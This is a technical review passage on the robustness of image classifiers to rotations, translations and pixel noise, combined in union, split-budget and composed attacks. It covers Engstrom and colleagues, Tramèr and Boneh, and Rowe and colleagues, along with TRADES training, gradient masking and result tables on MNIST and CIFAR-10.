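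The loss is also a complicated function of pixel noise, yet PGD usually finds noise close to the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters explains the difference. Intuitively, a search over thousands of pixel values can nearly always find some direction that increases the loss, whereas a search over three numbers soon reaches a point where no direction does.

The same failure occurs outside classification. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested an aircraft landing system that finds the corners of a runway in a photograph and calculates the aircraft's position from them. A modern version of PGD often did worse than random sampling when searching over camera rotation. They instead used an algorithm that divides the range of settings into boxes and repeatedly splits those that could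 still contain the worst case. In a search over rotation and contrast, it ruled out more than 80% of the range within ten rounds, but its guarantee holds only if the error changes smoothly enough with the settings.

Random tries take little compute, but they approach the worst case slowly. In the 2017 version, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 35.4% on the worst of 10 tries, 15.3% on the worst of 100 and 9.3% on the worst of 1,000, against 8.1% for the full grid. If every picture had been equally likely to fail on each try, ten tries would have brought accuracy below 1%. Some pictures are evidently much more fragile than others, and finding the few settings that break the sturdier ones takes many more tries.

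A grid can also miss errors that lie between its points. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested vision transformers, a newer type of network, on 169 whole-pixel translations and on 169 translations in half-pixel steps. One design, built to ignore whole-pixel shifts, kept its accuracy on the whole-pixel grid and lost a little on the half-pixel grid. Two ordinary transformers lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy, so switching to transformers had not removed the weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2024) likewise finds that modern networks still make errors on small, realistic translations.

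### Training on noise gives little protection against shifts

The table shows that l_∞ training did little for spatial robustness. On CIFAR-10 it raised grid accuracy from 2.8% to 6.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. On MNIST it reduced grid accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) cites Engstrom and colleagues as evidence that increasing robustness to noise can reduce robustness to shifts.

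The MNIST comparison deserves some caution because its results changed between versions of the paper. In 2017, the grid search reduced the standard network's accuracy to 0.01% and the noise-trained network's to 0.37%, and the researchers concluded that training on noise made no real difference. The standard network in the revision had a different clean accuracy, so it was not the same network. Both standard networks were about 99% accurate on clean digits, but they differed by 26 points under nearly the same attack. With that much variation, one pair of networks can't establish that training on noise generally does harm. The claim that it fails to protect is much safer, since the noise-trained networks scored below 8% in both versions and on both datasets. The researchers had no noise-trained ImageNet network to test because nobody could yet train one efficiently and reliably.

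Training on shifts worked better, at least on small images, raising CIFAR-10 grid accuracy to 58.9%. Training on the worst of ten random shifts raised it to 69.2%, and adding a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly shifted copies of each picture raised it to 77.3%. On ImageNet, training on random shifts added only 1.5 points of grid accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, but the worst-of-ten method reached 52.8% grid accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy.

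### Adding the noise

For the joint experiment, Engstrom and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy against the noise budget ε in three curves. The first is for PGD noise on the original image, so it measures R_noise. The second is for PGD noise on a randomly rotated and translated image, a composed test with a sampled shift. The third is for PGD combined with the grid search, a composed test with a worst-case shift.

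For each image and budget, the full paper ran a separate PGD attack at each of 1,519 grid points and kept the worst result. The workshop paper found the worst shift first and then added noise to that one image. This takes much less compute but can overstate robust accuracy, because the shift that does the most harm alone may not be the one that leaves the image most vulnerable to noise. Trying only the largest shifts would also save time but could miss the worst case, since the workshop paper's counts show that most, but not all, of the settings chosen by the joint attack were at the limits.

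The noise budgets were small. The largest was 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a quarter of RobustBench's budget, and 0.15 on MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, half the budget used to train the noise-robust network.

In the workshop paper, noise alone lowered the noise-trained MNIST network's accuracy by 2.1 points, random shifts alone lowered it by about 20, and the two together lowered it by 40, nearly twice the sum. Networks trained on shifts lost almost no accuracy to random shifts alone, but adding random shifts to noise of ε = 0.05 made them misclassify another 20% of the test set. A network that the group tried to train on random shifts and noise together learned nothing useful, even with ε as low as 0.1.

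The pattern in the full paper was more modest. Across the three datasets, both changes together reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate losses, except on MNIST, where the joint loss was larger. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the blending of neighbouring pixels might be responsible. That is plausible for digits, since blending turns sharp edges between black and white into greys, but they did not test it.

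The CIFAR-10 networks trained on shifts were another exception, but in the opposite direction. PGD was less effective on randomly shifted images than on the originals, and the paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that the networks' training included few upright, centred images. In the paper's 2017 version, one of these networks was slightly more accurate on randomly shifted images (91.1%) than on the originals (90.3%), which is consistent with this explanation.

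### What "additive" can mean

A joint loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses doesn't show whether shifts and noise interact if the shifts alone bring accuracy near zero. The grid search alone lowers the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 2.8%. If noise alone lowered it by 20 points, the separate losses would sum to about 110 points, but the joint attack can't remove more than 92.6. The comparison is more informative for random shifts, or for the CIFAR-10 network trained on shifts, which still has 58.9% accuracy after the grid search.

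Even well above zero, additive losses don't show that the two changes act independently. Let L_shift, L_noise and L_both be the accuracy lost to each attack, let o be the share of images that the network gets right when clean but that either change alone can break, and let g be the union-composition gap. If the attacker is free to leave out either change, then

$$L_{\text{both}} = L_{\text{shift}} + L_{\text{noise}} - o + g .$$

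The sum counts images in the overlap twice, so o must be subtracted, and g adds the images that fail only under both changes. The losses are additive exactly when o = g. This happens if shifts and noise break entirely different images and no image fails only under both. It also happens if 15% of images fail under each change alone and another 15% fail only under both, even though the interaction is then large. Accuracy curves look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of which images failed under which attack.

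Additive losses are not enough to establish that the two kinds of perturbation are "fairly orthogonal", as Engstrom and colleagues call them. The workshop's MNIST result is stronger evidence, and it points to interaction. The separate losses add up to about 22 points, but the combined loss is 40, so most of the other 18 must come from digits that withstood each change alone and failed under both.

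### Cropped edges and black corners

All these figures may reflect more than the rotation itself. Turning a square picture by 30 degrees inside a fixed frame also pushes its corners out of view and leaves about 15% of the frame empty. The network might fail because part of the object is missing, or because its training images had no black triangles in the corners.

To test the effect of cropping, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it could leave the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. The grid search still reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 15.4%, a bigger drop than without the canvas. Cropping therefore can't be the main cause of the failures.

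The canvas leaves the black corners in place, so Engstrom and colleagues also filled the empty space with a mirror image of the picture's edge. The standard CIFAR-10 network did slightly worse with mirrored corners (5.4%) than with black ones (8.1%), so the black corners were not what fooled it. The filling mattered much more for networks trained on shifts. One trained with black corners scored 59.9% on the grid with black corners and 40.6% with mirrored ones. Training on a random mix of the two brought the scores to 57.0% and 52.6%. A network can evidently learn to cope with one kind of filling in addition to rotation, so a test that uses the same filling as the training overstates how well the network handles tilted pictures in general.

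When a real camera tilts, the corners of its image show more of the scene, which neither way of filling them reproduces. Theau and Ducoffe also chose mirrored edges. *Alias-Free ViT* avoids empty space by moving pixels that leave one side of the image to the opposite side, which no camera does. Engstrom and colleagues ran their padding controls on shifts alone, so it is unclear how much the filling contributes to the joint losses, where PGD can alter the filled corners as well as the picture.

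## One budget split between rotation and noise: Tramèr and Boneh, 2019

Engstrom and colleagues let their attacker use a full rotation budget and a full noise budget on the same image. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh studied a more limited attacker. They asked whether a classifier that resists an attacker who may either rotate an image or add noise to it, whichever works better, also resists one who does a little of each.

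A system that handles rotated pictures and noisy pictures separately can still fail on pictures that are both. Tramèr and Boneh describe such a system in a footnote, for another purpose. Rotated CIFAR-10 pictures have black corners, which are easy to detect, so a developer could send every picture with black corners to a network trained on rotations and every other picture to a network trained on noise. The system would handle rotated pictures about as well as the first network and noisy pictures about as well as the second. But a slightly rotated picture with noise on it would go to the rotation-trained network, which had 0% accuracy under noise in their tests.

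### The affine attack

Tramèr and Boneh call their mixed attack an affine attack. For each image the attacker picks a fraction β between 0 and 1, then uses up to β of the spatial budget and up to 1 − β of the noise budget. With β = 1/2, limits of 30 degrees, 3 pixels and 4/255 become 15 degrees, 1.5 pixels and 2/255. If βS is the range of shift settings shrunk by the factor β, robust accuracy under this attack is

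$$R_{\text{affine}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{0\le\beta\le 1}\ \min_{s\in\beta S}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le(1-\beta)\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_s(x_i)+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

With β = 1 the attacker has only the shift, and with β = 0 only the noise, so the affine attacker has every option that the union attacker has. An attacker with both budgets in full, like the one in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), has more options still. Therefore

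$$R_{\text{comp}}\ \le\ R_{\text{affine}}\ \le\ R_{\text{union}},$$

and any drop from union to affine accuracy is a lower bound on the union-composition gap, provided the searches are good.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The theory in the paper uses an artificial task with two classes, adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each example comes from three random draws:

1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
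2. The strong feature x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α.
3. The d weak features x₁ to x_d come independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

If α = 2 and d = 200, η is about 0.14. The sign of one weak feature then matches the label only 55.6% of the time, but the sign of the weak features' sum matches it 97.7% of the time. The strong feature alone does equally well.

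An attacker with an l_∞ budget of 2η, or 0.28, can lower every weak feature of a +1 example by 2η. This moves their mean from +η to −η, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The same noise moves the strong feature only from about 1 to about 0.72. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore robust to this noise, while one that uses only the weak features fails.

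Rotation has the opposite effect. Tramèr and Boneh place the features on a grid, like pixels. The weak features are statistically interchangeable, so a rotation or translation matters only if it moves the strong feature, x₀. They model this as a swap that sends x₀ to one of M fixed positions. Translations of up to 3 pixels each way give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. A classifier can ignore all of these positions and use the remaining weak features, but then it has no defence against noise.

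### Why resisting one attack costs the other

The argument is easiest to follow with l_1 noise in place of rotation. The l_1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an l_1 attacker can use the whole budget on one feature. If the strong feature is exactly +1 or −1, as in the original version of the task, an l_1 budget of 2 is enough to flip it.

Suppose an input has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −η. It could be a +1 example whose weak features the l_∞ attacker has flipped, or a −1 example whose strong feature the l_1 attacker has flipped. The two cases have identical statistics, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore average at most 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of perturbations mutually exclusive.

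Their Theorem 2 shows that l_∞ noise and rotation are nearly mutually exclusive in this task. With a noise budget of 2η, every classifier has an average error across the two attacks of at least

$$\tfrac12 - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\right).$$

A rotation can't change the strong feature's value, which complicates the proof, but it can hide that feature among the weak ones. The attacker first moves the strong feature to a random one of the M positions, where a value near +1 doesn't stand out because weak features often take such values. The attacker then fills the empty position with a weak feature whose value is near −1. Of 48 weak features from a +1 example, about ten lie between −1.5 and −0.5, so one is easy to find. The result looks almost like an input with a strong feature from the −1 class and weak features from the +1 class, and the argument about l_1 noise applies again. The resemblance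 gets closer as M grows, so the correction shrinks.

For M = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error rate below 10% under noise, and another has an error rate below 10% under rotation. Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that no single classifier can have an average error rate below about 42.5% across the two perturbations, so none can have a union accuracy above about 57.5%.

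### When mixing helps the attacker

Theorem 2 bounds how well a classifier can perform against a union attacker. Claim 3 and Theorem 4 are about how much an attacker gains by mixing perturbation types, and both assume a linear classifier with score w·x + b.

Claim 3 says that mixing two kinds of l_p noise gains nothing over the union. If the attacker adds βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂ to the input, the score changes by

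$$\beta\,(w\cdot r_1)+(1-\beta)\,(w\cdot r_2),$$

which is a weighted average of the two separate changes and can't exceed the larger one. If the full l_∞ budget lowers the score by 3 and the full l_1 budget lowers it by 2, half of each lowers it by 2.5, so the attacker should have stuck to l_∞ noise.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, state the same fact geometrically. Mixtures of noise from two balls fill the convex hull of their union, the smallest convex shape that contains both. A linear classifier's correct region is one side of a flat boundary, so if it contains both balls, it also contains the hull. In a space with the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest l_2 ball inside the hull can have up to 5.3 times the radius of the largest one inside the union. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat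 Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses this result to motivate training against only l_1 and l_∞ noise, with the aim of also protecting against the norms in between.

Claim 3 also covers classifiers that are linear near each data point, but it can fail for others. Tramèr and Boneh construct an example in the same task, with an l_∞ budget of 3/√d and an l_1 budget of 3. A classifier that combines the weak features with only the sign of the strong feature limits the damage the l_1 attacker can do and keeps at least 65% accuracy against the union. A mixed attacker can use two thirds of the l_∞ budget to move the weak features' mean to zero and a third of the l_1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The input then doesn't depend on the label, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

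By Theorem 4, mixing noise with a spatial change does help the attacker, even against a linear classifier, provided all the weights are positive and the strong feature has the largest. This is because a small movement can do as much damage as a large one. If the most harmful swap for some input is with the neighbouring position, the affine attacker can use the leftover budget for noise, while an attacker limited to rotation has no use for it.

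The proof constructs such an input. Let u be the most that full-budget noise can lower the score, and let the input start with a score of 1.1u. Noise alone leaves 0.1u. The proof chooses feature values so that the worst swap also costs exactly u, so the swap alone leaves 0.1u as well, and the input survives the union attack. The swap uses only two of the M positions, counting the original one, so β = 2/M is enough. The mixed attack leaves a score of

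$$1.1u-u-\Big(1-\frac{2}{M}\Big)u=-\Big(0.9-\frac{2}{M}\Big)u,$$

or −0.86u for M = 49, and the label is wrong. This is much like the four-feature example given earlier, but with a split budget. Measuring the spatial budget by distance wouldn't change the outcome. A one-pixel move out of three would use a third of the budget, and the remaining two thirds of the noise would still bring the score to −0.57u.

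The theorem proves that the affine attacker causes more errors, but not how many more. Neither it nor Theorem 2 gives a number to expect on photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like theirs are far simpler than real data. The hiding step seems to me the weakest part of the argument. The strong feature in the task is a single number, which is unrecognisable once it sits among similar numbers, whereas a wheel turned by 20 degrees still looks like a wheel. The argument would not apply to a network that learned to recognise wheels at any angle. *Can we have it all?*, a later paper, includes experiments and also proves a trade-off between spatial robustness and robustness to pixel noise, but again in a simple statistical setting.

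### Training on both attacks and testing the mixture

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against two attacks at once by making two attacked versions of each training image, one with each attack. In "max" training, the network learns from whichever version has the higher loss, and in "avg" training, it learns from both. The computation required by either method grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

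The noise budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The shifts had the same limits as in Engstrom and colleagues' work, and the union test used a grid search over them. The table gives the accuracy of the "max" networks on 1,000 test images. The ceiling is the lower of the two accuracies reached by networks trained separately against each attack. It is the best union accuracy possible if training against both attacks does not lower accuracy against either one.

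| Dataset and attacks | Ceiling | Union | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l_∞ noise and shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ noise and shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ noise and l_1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

When the second attack was a shift, networks trained on noise alone had union accuracies of 0.2% on MNIST and 8.7% on CIFAR-10, so training on both attacks greatly improved union accuracy. "Avg" training did almost as well as "max", with 82.9% and 65.2%. The union scores fall 5 to 8 points short of the ceiling, which is a real loss but far from the near-exclusion of Theorem 2. On MNIST, the "max" network was 89.6% accurate under noise and 85.6% under shifts. Together with the union score, these figures imply that 8.6% of the digits failed under both attacks when applied separately, so the two attacks mostly broke the same digits. On CIFAR-10, networks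 trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised images because they failed to learn features that withstood both attacks.

Mixing shifts with noise lowered accuracy by another 21.2 points on MNIST and 9.7 on CIFAR-10. About a quarter of the MNIST digits and 15% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that survived the union test failed the affine one. Mixing two kinds of noise lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points. This is close to Claim 3, and Tramèr and Boneh read it as agreement, but the claim predicts no drop. Either the network isn't quite linear near the data, or the mixed attack found some errors that a longer search with one kind of noise would also have found.

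Union accuracy over several kinds of l_p noise is still a standard measure, so this pattern affects how to read newer work. *S2O* (2026) uses the measure on CIFAR-10. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, ahead of two earlier methods on both. A union score over noise and rotation is a poor guide to how a network handles mixtures of the two, but union scores over l_p noise alone are a fair guide to mixtures of that noise if the 3-point drop is typical.

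### How the mixed attack searched

To mix a shift with noise, the attack picked random rotations and translations within limits scaled by β, ran an l_∞ attack with budget (1 − β)ε on each transformed image, and kept the worst result. To mix two kinds of noise, it updated them in turn. The code for *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* draws β at random for each image and repetition unless the user fixes it.

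This is a weaker search than the grid in the union test. Engstrom and colleagues had found that random tries approach the worst rotation slowly, and here each try also needs a good split between rotation and noise. The paper doesn't report how many tries the attack made. A more thorough search could only lower the affine scores, so the drops of 21.2 and 9.7 points are more likely too small than too large.

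The code also adds the noise before rotating the picture, while the composed test defined above adds it afterwards. The blending from rotation can't push any pixel's noise over the budget, so an attacker who adds noise afterwards can reproduce anything the code's attacker does and can also alter the black corners. This is another reason to treat the affine scores as upper bounds.

The networks in the table were trained on both attacks but never on a mixture. Some of the drop may therefore come from the lack of training on mixed attacks, and the experiments don't show how much would remain after such training.

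### Gradient masking

Tramèr and Boneh left mixtures of l_p noise on MNIST out of the experiment because of gradient masking, which occurs when a network misclassifies some inputs the attacker is allowed to produce, but its gradients don't point toward them. PGD then fails to find these inputs, so the network looks robust when it isn't.

The clearest case is the MNIST network trained on l_∞ noise alone. Its accuracy under l_2 noise of size 2 was 78.1% against PGD but 14.0% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients. Accuracy was 11.3% when an image counted as an error if any l_2 attack succeeded on it.

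The cause was visible in the network's first layer. Most pixels in MNIST are pure black (0) or pure white (1), and the network had learned filters that output zero for any pixel below a threshold of 0.3. An l_∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past this threshold, but an l_2 attacker can, by making bigger changes to fewer pixels. Below the threshold, however, the filters' slope is exactly zero. The loss is therefore flat there, and PGD gets stuck because it has no gradient to indicate which pixels to change.

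Training against l_1, l_2 and l_∞ noise together still let the network lower its loss by blocking PGD and the similar attacks that generated its training images, instead of becoming robust. The "max" network had 75.7% accuracy under l_2 PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. Its union accuracy over all three kinds of noise was 52.4%.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained their own versions and got lower scores with the same noise budgets, 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". They found the same threshold filters in the networks that gradient-free attacks broke. Nearly all the networks from their search over training settings scored above 50% against gradient attacks alone, and a single gradient-free attack caused most of the drop from those scores. Their own training method tries a step for each kind of noise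 at every stage of the attack and keeps the most harmful step. This method produced fewer threshold filters and reached 58.4%.

Masking may be mostly a problem with black-and-white digits. A reviewer of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* noted that it didn't seem to occur on CIFAR-10, where the gradient-free l_1 attack was weaker than the gradient-based ones.

In a joint test, masking can distort the union-composition gap in either direction. Noise alone might be enough to make the model misclassify a digit, but PGD can't find that noise if the gradient is zero. Rotating the digit blends black and white pixels into greys, some of which are above the threshold, where the gradient is informative again. If PGD now succeeds, the tester wrongly records that the digit fails only under rotation and noise together. The opposite error occurs if the gradient vanishes on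 the shifted image and PGD misses a real joint failure. Running a gradient-free attack on both the original and the shifted images would help catch either error.

The first mistake probably didn't inflate the 21-point drop on MNIST by much, because that test used l_∞ noise, and Tramèr and Boneh found no sign of masking there. Against the network trained on l_∞ noise, PGD lowered accuracy to 91.1%, while a gradient-free attack lowered it only to 98.5%. But that comparison used upright digits, and the grey pixels appear only when a digit is rotated.

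## Both budgets in full: Rowe and colleagues, 2022

Under the affine attack, the more the attacker rotates an image, the less noise they can add. Luke Rowe, Benjamin Thérien and colleagues call this an unreasonable limit in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. They argue that people can't see the noise on a rotated photograph, so a robust classifier should be no easier to attack after the rotation than before it.

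Allowing both budgets in full seems right when the tilt comes from the camera, because whoever edits the photograph afterwards can hide as much noise in it as in a level picture. The split budget of Tramèr and Boneh suits a tester who wants to cap the total change to a picture and thinks a large rotation should use up most of that allowance.

Rowe and colleagues draw a noise ball of full size around every rotated and translated version of the image. The attacker may use anything in

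$$\mathcal{C}(x)=\bigcup_{s\in S}\big\{\,T_s(x)+\delta:\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\big\}.$$

S again allows 30 degrees of rotation and 3 pixels of translation in each direction. The noise budget ε is 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10.

Engstrom and colleagues had already used both budgets in full, but with much weaker noise. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, had built the same kind of set from slight warps of the image instead of rotations. Rowe and colleagues mainly added a theorem about linear classifiers and a comparison of several ways to train against the composed attack.

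### A 50% ceiling for linear classifiers

The theorem concerns nearly the same artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh used, with one strong feature, many weak features of mean yη, and rotations that can move the strong feature to any of M positions. The task now has d features in total, and the strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise.

Theorem 4.1 covers classifiers that output the sign of a weighted sum of the features. If p ≥ 1/2, η ≥ 1/√d and d ≥ 24, none of them can exceed 50% accuracy in the composed test with ε = 2η and M = d/8. Without an attacker, the task can be easy. When η = 3/√d, just adding up the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

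The proof derives the form of the best linear classifier. On a positive example, noise of size 2η moves the mean of every weak feature from +η to −η, so any weight on a feature outside the M positions does harm. If the weights inside the M positions were unequal, the attacker could move the strong feature to the position with the least weight, where it would affect the classifier less, or not at all if the weight were zero. The best classifier therefore adds up the features at all M positions with equal weight.

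Swapping two features doesn't change their sum, so only the noise still matters. Take a positive example whose strong feature is +1. Noise lowers the strong feature to 1 − 2η and the other M − 1 features to −η on average, which gives a mean total of

$$(1-2\eta)-(M-1)\eta \;=\; 1-(M+1)\eta .$$

The total follows a normal distribution, so when its mean is zero or below, the classifier is right at most half the time. With d = 800, M = 100 and η = 0.036, the mean is about −2.6. The classifier is right even less often on examples whose strong feature points the wrong way.

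The published proof contains a sign error near the end, which turns M + 1 into M + 3. With the sign corrected, d has to be at least 47. The theorem as stated is false at d = 24, where M is 3 and a classifier that adds up the three features is right about 55% of the time if the strong feature is always correct. The error doesn't matter for images, which have far more than 47 pixel values. The condition on M is stricter than it needs to be, since the same arithmetic works for any M of at least √d − 1. For 784 features, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, 27 positions are enough, and translations of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49.

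Rowe and colleagues suggest that deep networks may escape this limit. In the artificial task, deep networks can't escape it by much, because Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 covers every classifier in a slightly different version of the task, and an upper bound on union accuracy is also an upper bound on composed accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh estimated this bound numerically at 57.5% for M = 49. The limit may be less restrictive for real photographs, but only experiments can show by how much.

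### The TRADES loss and its variants

All the networks in the experiments were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). That paper divides errors under attack into natural errors, which are images the classifier gets wrong even when clean, and boundary errors, which are images it gets right when clean but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

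Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single feature between 0 and 1, where the correct label alternates from one interval of width ε to the next. The best ordinary classifier follows the alternation and makes no natural errors, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can move every point into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, even under attack.

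TRADES gives each group its own term in the training loss:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\;\beta\max_{x'\in A(x)}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

Here f(x) stands for the network's predicted probabilities, and A(x) is the set of attacked versions of x. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean image and its worst attacked version, regardless of the label. Standard adversarial training instead compares the prediction for the attacked image with the label.

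The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. In a CIFAR-10 test by Zhang and colleagues, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under noise from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

Zhang and colleagues used a noise ball for A(x). Rowe and colleagues kept the loss and changed the set, which gave them five kinds of training:

- **Noise:** PGD searches the l_∞ ball. For β = 6, this is the network that Zhang and colleagues had released.
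- **Shifts:** the program tries ten random rotations and translations and keeps the one that changes the prediction most.
- **Union:** the program finds a noisy version and a shifted version, then trains on whichever changes the prediction more.
- **Composition:** the program finds the worst of ten random shifts, then runs PGD on the shifted image.
- **TRADES-All:** for each image, the program picks noise, a shift or a composition at random, with equal odds.

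### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies for β = 6. PGD took 20 steps, and the search for the worst shift used a grid.

| Trained on | Clean | Noise | Shifts | Union | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 93.68% | 0.00% | 25.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Noise | 84.92% | 56.63% | 18.51% | 11.19% | 4.49% |
| Shifts | 94.91% | 0.01% | 81.98% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Union | 84.72% | 54.77% | 77.39% | 53.65% | 20.43% |
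| Composition | 82.77% | 44.47% | 68.01% | 42.81% | 23.69% |
| TRADES-All | 83.65% | 54.00% | 76.01% | 53.53% | 40.24% |

The noise-trained network is the kind that would rank well on a pixel-noise leaderboard, but it classifies only 4.5% of images correctly in the composed test. Rotation and translation alone cause most of the drop, lowering its accuracy to 18.5%.

The union-trained network and TRADES-All differ by about one point on clean images, by less than that under noise, and by 0.1 points in the union test, which alone would give no reason to prefer either. The composed test separates them by almost 20 points, with the union-trained network falling from 53.7% to 20.4% and TRADES-All from 53.5% to 40.2%.

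TRADES-All was also faster to train, taking about 30 hours on one GPU compared with 47 for composition training and 50 for union training, because it runs PGD and the shift search each on only two thirds of the images.

### A stronger noise attack, and MNIST

Rowe and colleagues repeated every noise test with Adaptive Auto Attack, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) describe in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. The attack runs PGD with many restarts. It records which starting directions succeed against a network and favours similar ones, whereas ordinary PGD restarts from random points. It also stops working on the images that look hardest to attack and uses the saved steps on the rest. It found slightly more errors than AutoAttack on every one of nearly 50 defended networks, usually with about a tenth of the computation.

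These are the composed accuracies for β = 6 under both attacks:

| Trained on | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, adaptive | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.49% | 3.52% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Union | 20.43% | 14.25% | 69.97% | 44.52% |
| Composition | 23.69% | 19.40% | 72.54% | 58.21% |
| TRADES-All | 40.24% | 35.33% | 75.38% | 61.74% |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowers the scores by up to 6 points but does not change their order. Part of the difference comes from how the testers set up PGD. Liu and colleagues tested the same noise-trained network on upright images using a better version of PGD, with four restarts and a different loss. They got 54.0%, compared with 56.6% for the simpler PGD and 53.0% for the adaptive attack.

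The MNIST results show the same broad pattern, with higher scores. The noise-trained network was 96.1% accurate under PGD noise and 0.6% under shifts. The union-trained network and TRADES-All both scored above 92% in the union test under PGD, and both lost far more accuracy in the composed test.

On MNIST, PGD overestimates the networks' robustness much more once the digits are rotated. Switching from PGD to the adaptive attack lowers TRADES-All's accuracy by 3 points on upright digits and by nearly 14 in the composed test. For the union-trained network, the drops are 3 and 25 points. As a result, the gap between the two networks in the composed test is 5 points under PGD but 17 under the adaptive attack. A tester who compared the two attacks only on upright digits would have concluded that PGD was nearly good enough.

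Gradient masking could explain this, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines overestimated robustness in networks trained with this loss. Alternatively, PGD may only need more steps or restarts on rotated digits. The adaptive attack also uses gradients, so if masking is the cause, even 61.7% may be well above the true figure. Rowe and colleagues did not run a gradient-free attack.

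### Why training on compositions alone did worse

On CIFAR-10, TRADES-All scored 40.2% in the composed test and training on compositions scored 23.7%, even though TRADES-All used only a third as many composed examples. Training on compositions also did worse on clean images, under noise and under shifts, so the network had not simply specialised in one attack at the expense of the others.

Rowe and colleagues attribute TRADES-All's success to the stability of its outputs. For 128 CIFAR-10 images, they measured how far each network's outputs moved when they rotated and translated the image and then ran ten steps of PGD. TRADES-All's outputs moved least among the networks with some robustness to noise, and the movement stayed about the same over a wide range of rotations. But a network whose outputs barely move under an attack is robust to that attack almost by definition, so the measurement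 describes the difference between the networks without explaining why mixed training produced it.

Raising β from 3 to 6 puts more weight on the attacked images. Under PGD, this increased composed accuracy from 37.6% to 40.2% for TRADES-All and from 10.5% to 20.4% for the union-trained network, but lowered it from 30.1% to 23.7% for the composition-trained network. The composition-trained network probably got worse at resisting the attack it was trained on because its training examples were too hard to learn from. Engstrom and colleagues had seen an extreme case, in which an MNIST network learned nothing useful from random shifts with noise added. TRADES-All gives the network easier examples two thirds of the time.

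MNIST fits this account fairly well. Its digits are much easier to classify, and composition training beat TRADES-All in the composed test at β = 1 (71.4% to 68.6% under PGD) and β = 3 (73.7% to 72.7%). TRADES-All did better only at β = 6. Mixing is therefore not always better, though Rowe and colleagues stress the β = 6 result in their summary of the MNIST results.

Rowe and colleagues trained one network per setting, all from the same random seed, so the MNIST differences of one to three points could be chance. The 16-point difference on CIFAR-10 is probably too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of at most 1.2 points in robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 networks, although they measured it under noise alone.

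*RAMP* (2024), which covers unions of several kinds of l_p noise, concludes that methods which don't always train on the strongest attack are no better than those that do. Rowe and colleagues found much the same in their union test, where TRADES-All did as well as union training. TRADES-All did better only in the composed test, and union training never includes composed examples.

*StyleAT* (2026), a face recognition method, also trains on a mixture. One part of its loss preserves accuracy on clean photographs, another uses faces with adversarial edits to their appearance, and a third uses edited faces with PGD noise added. Adding the noise did not reduce robustness to the edits alone.

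### The worst rotation may be the wrong place to add noise

The composed test has the same two stages as composition training, but uses a grid search instead of ten random shifts. Engstrom and colleagues' workshop paper took the same shortcut of choosing the worst shift before adding noise. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the worst shift alone is also the worst shift to combine with noise.

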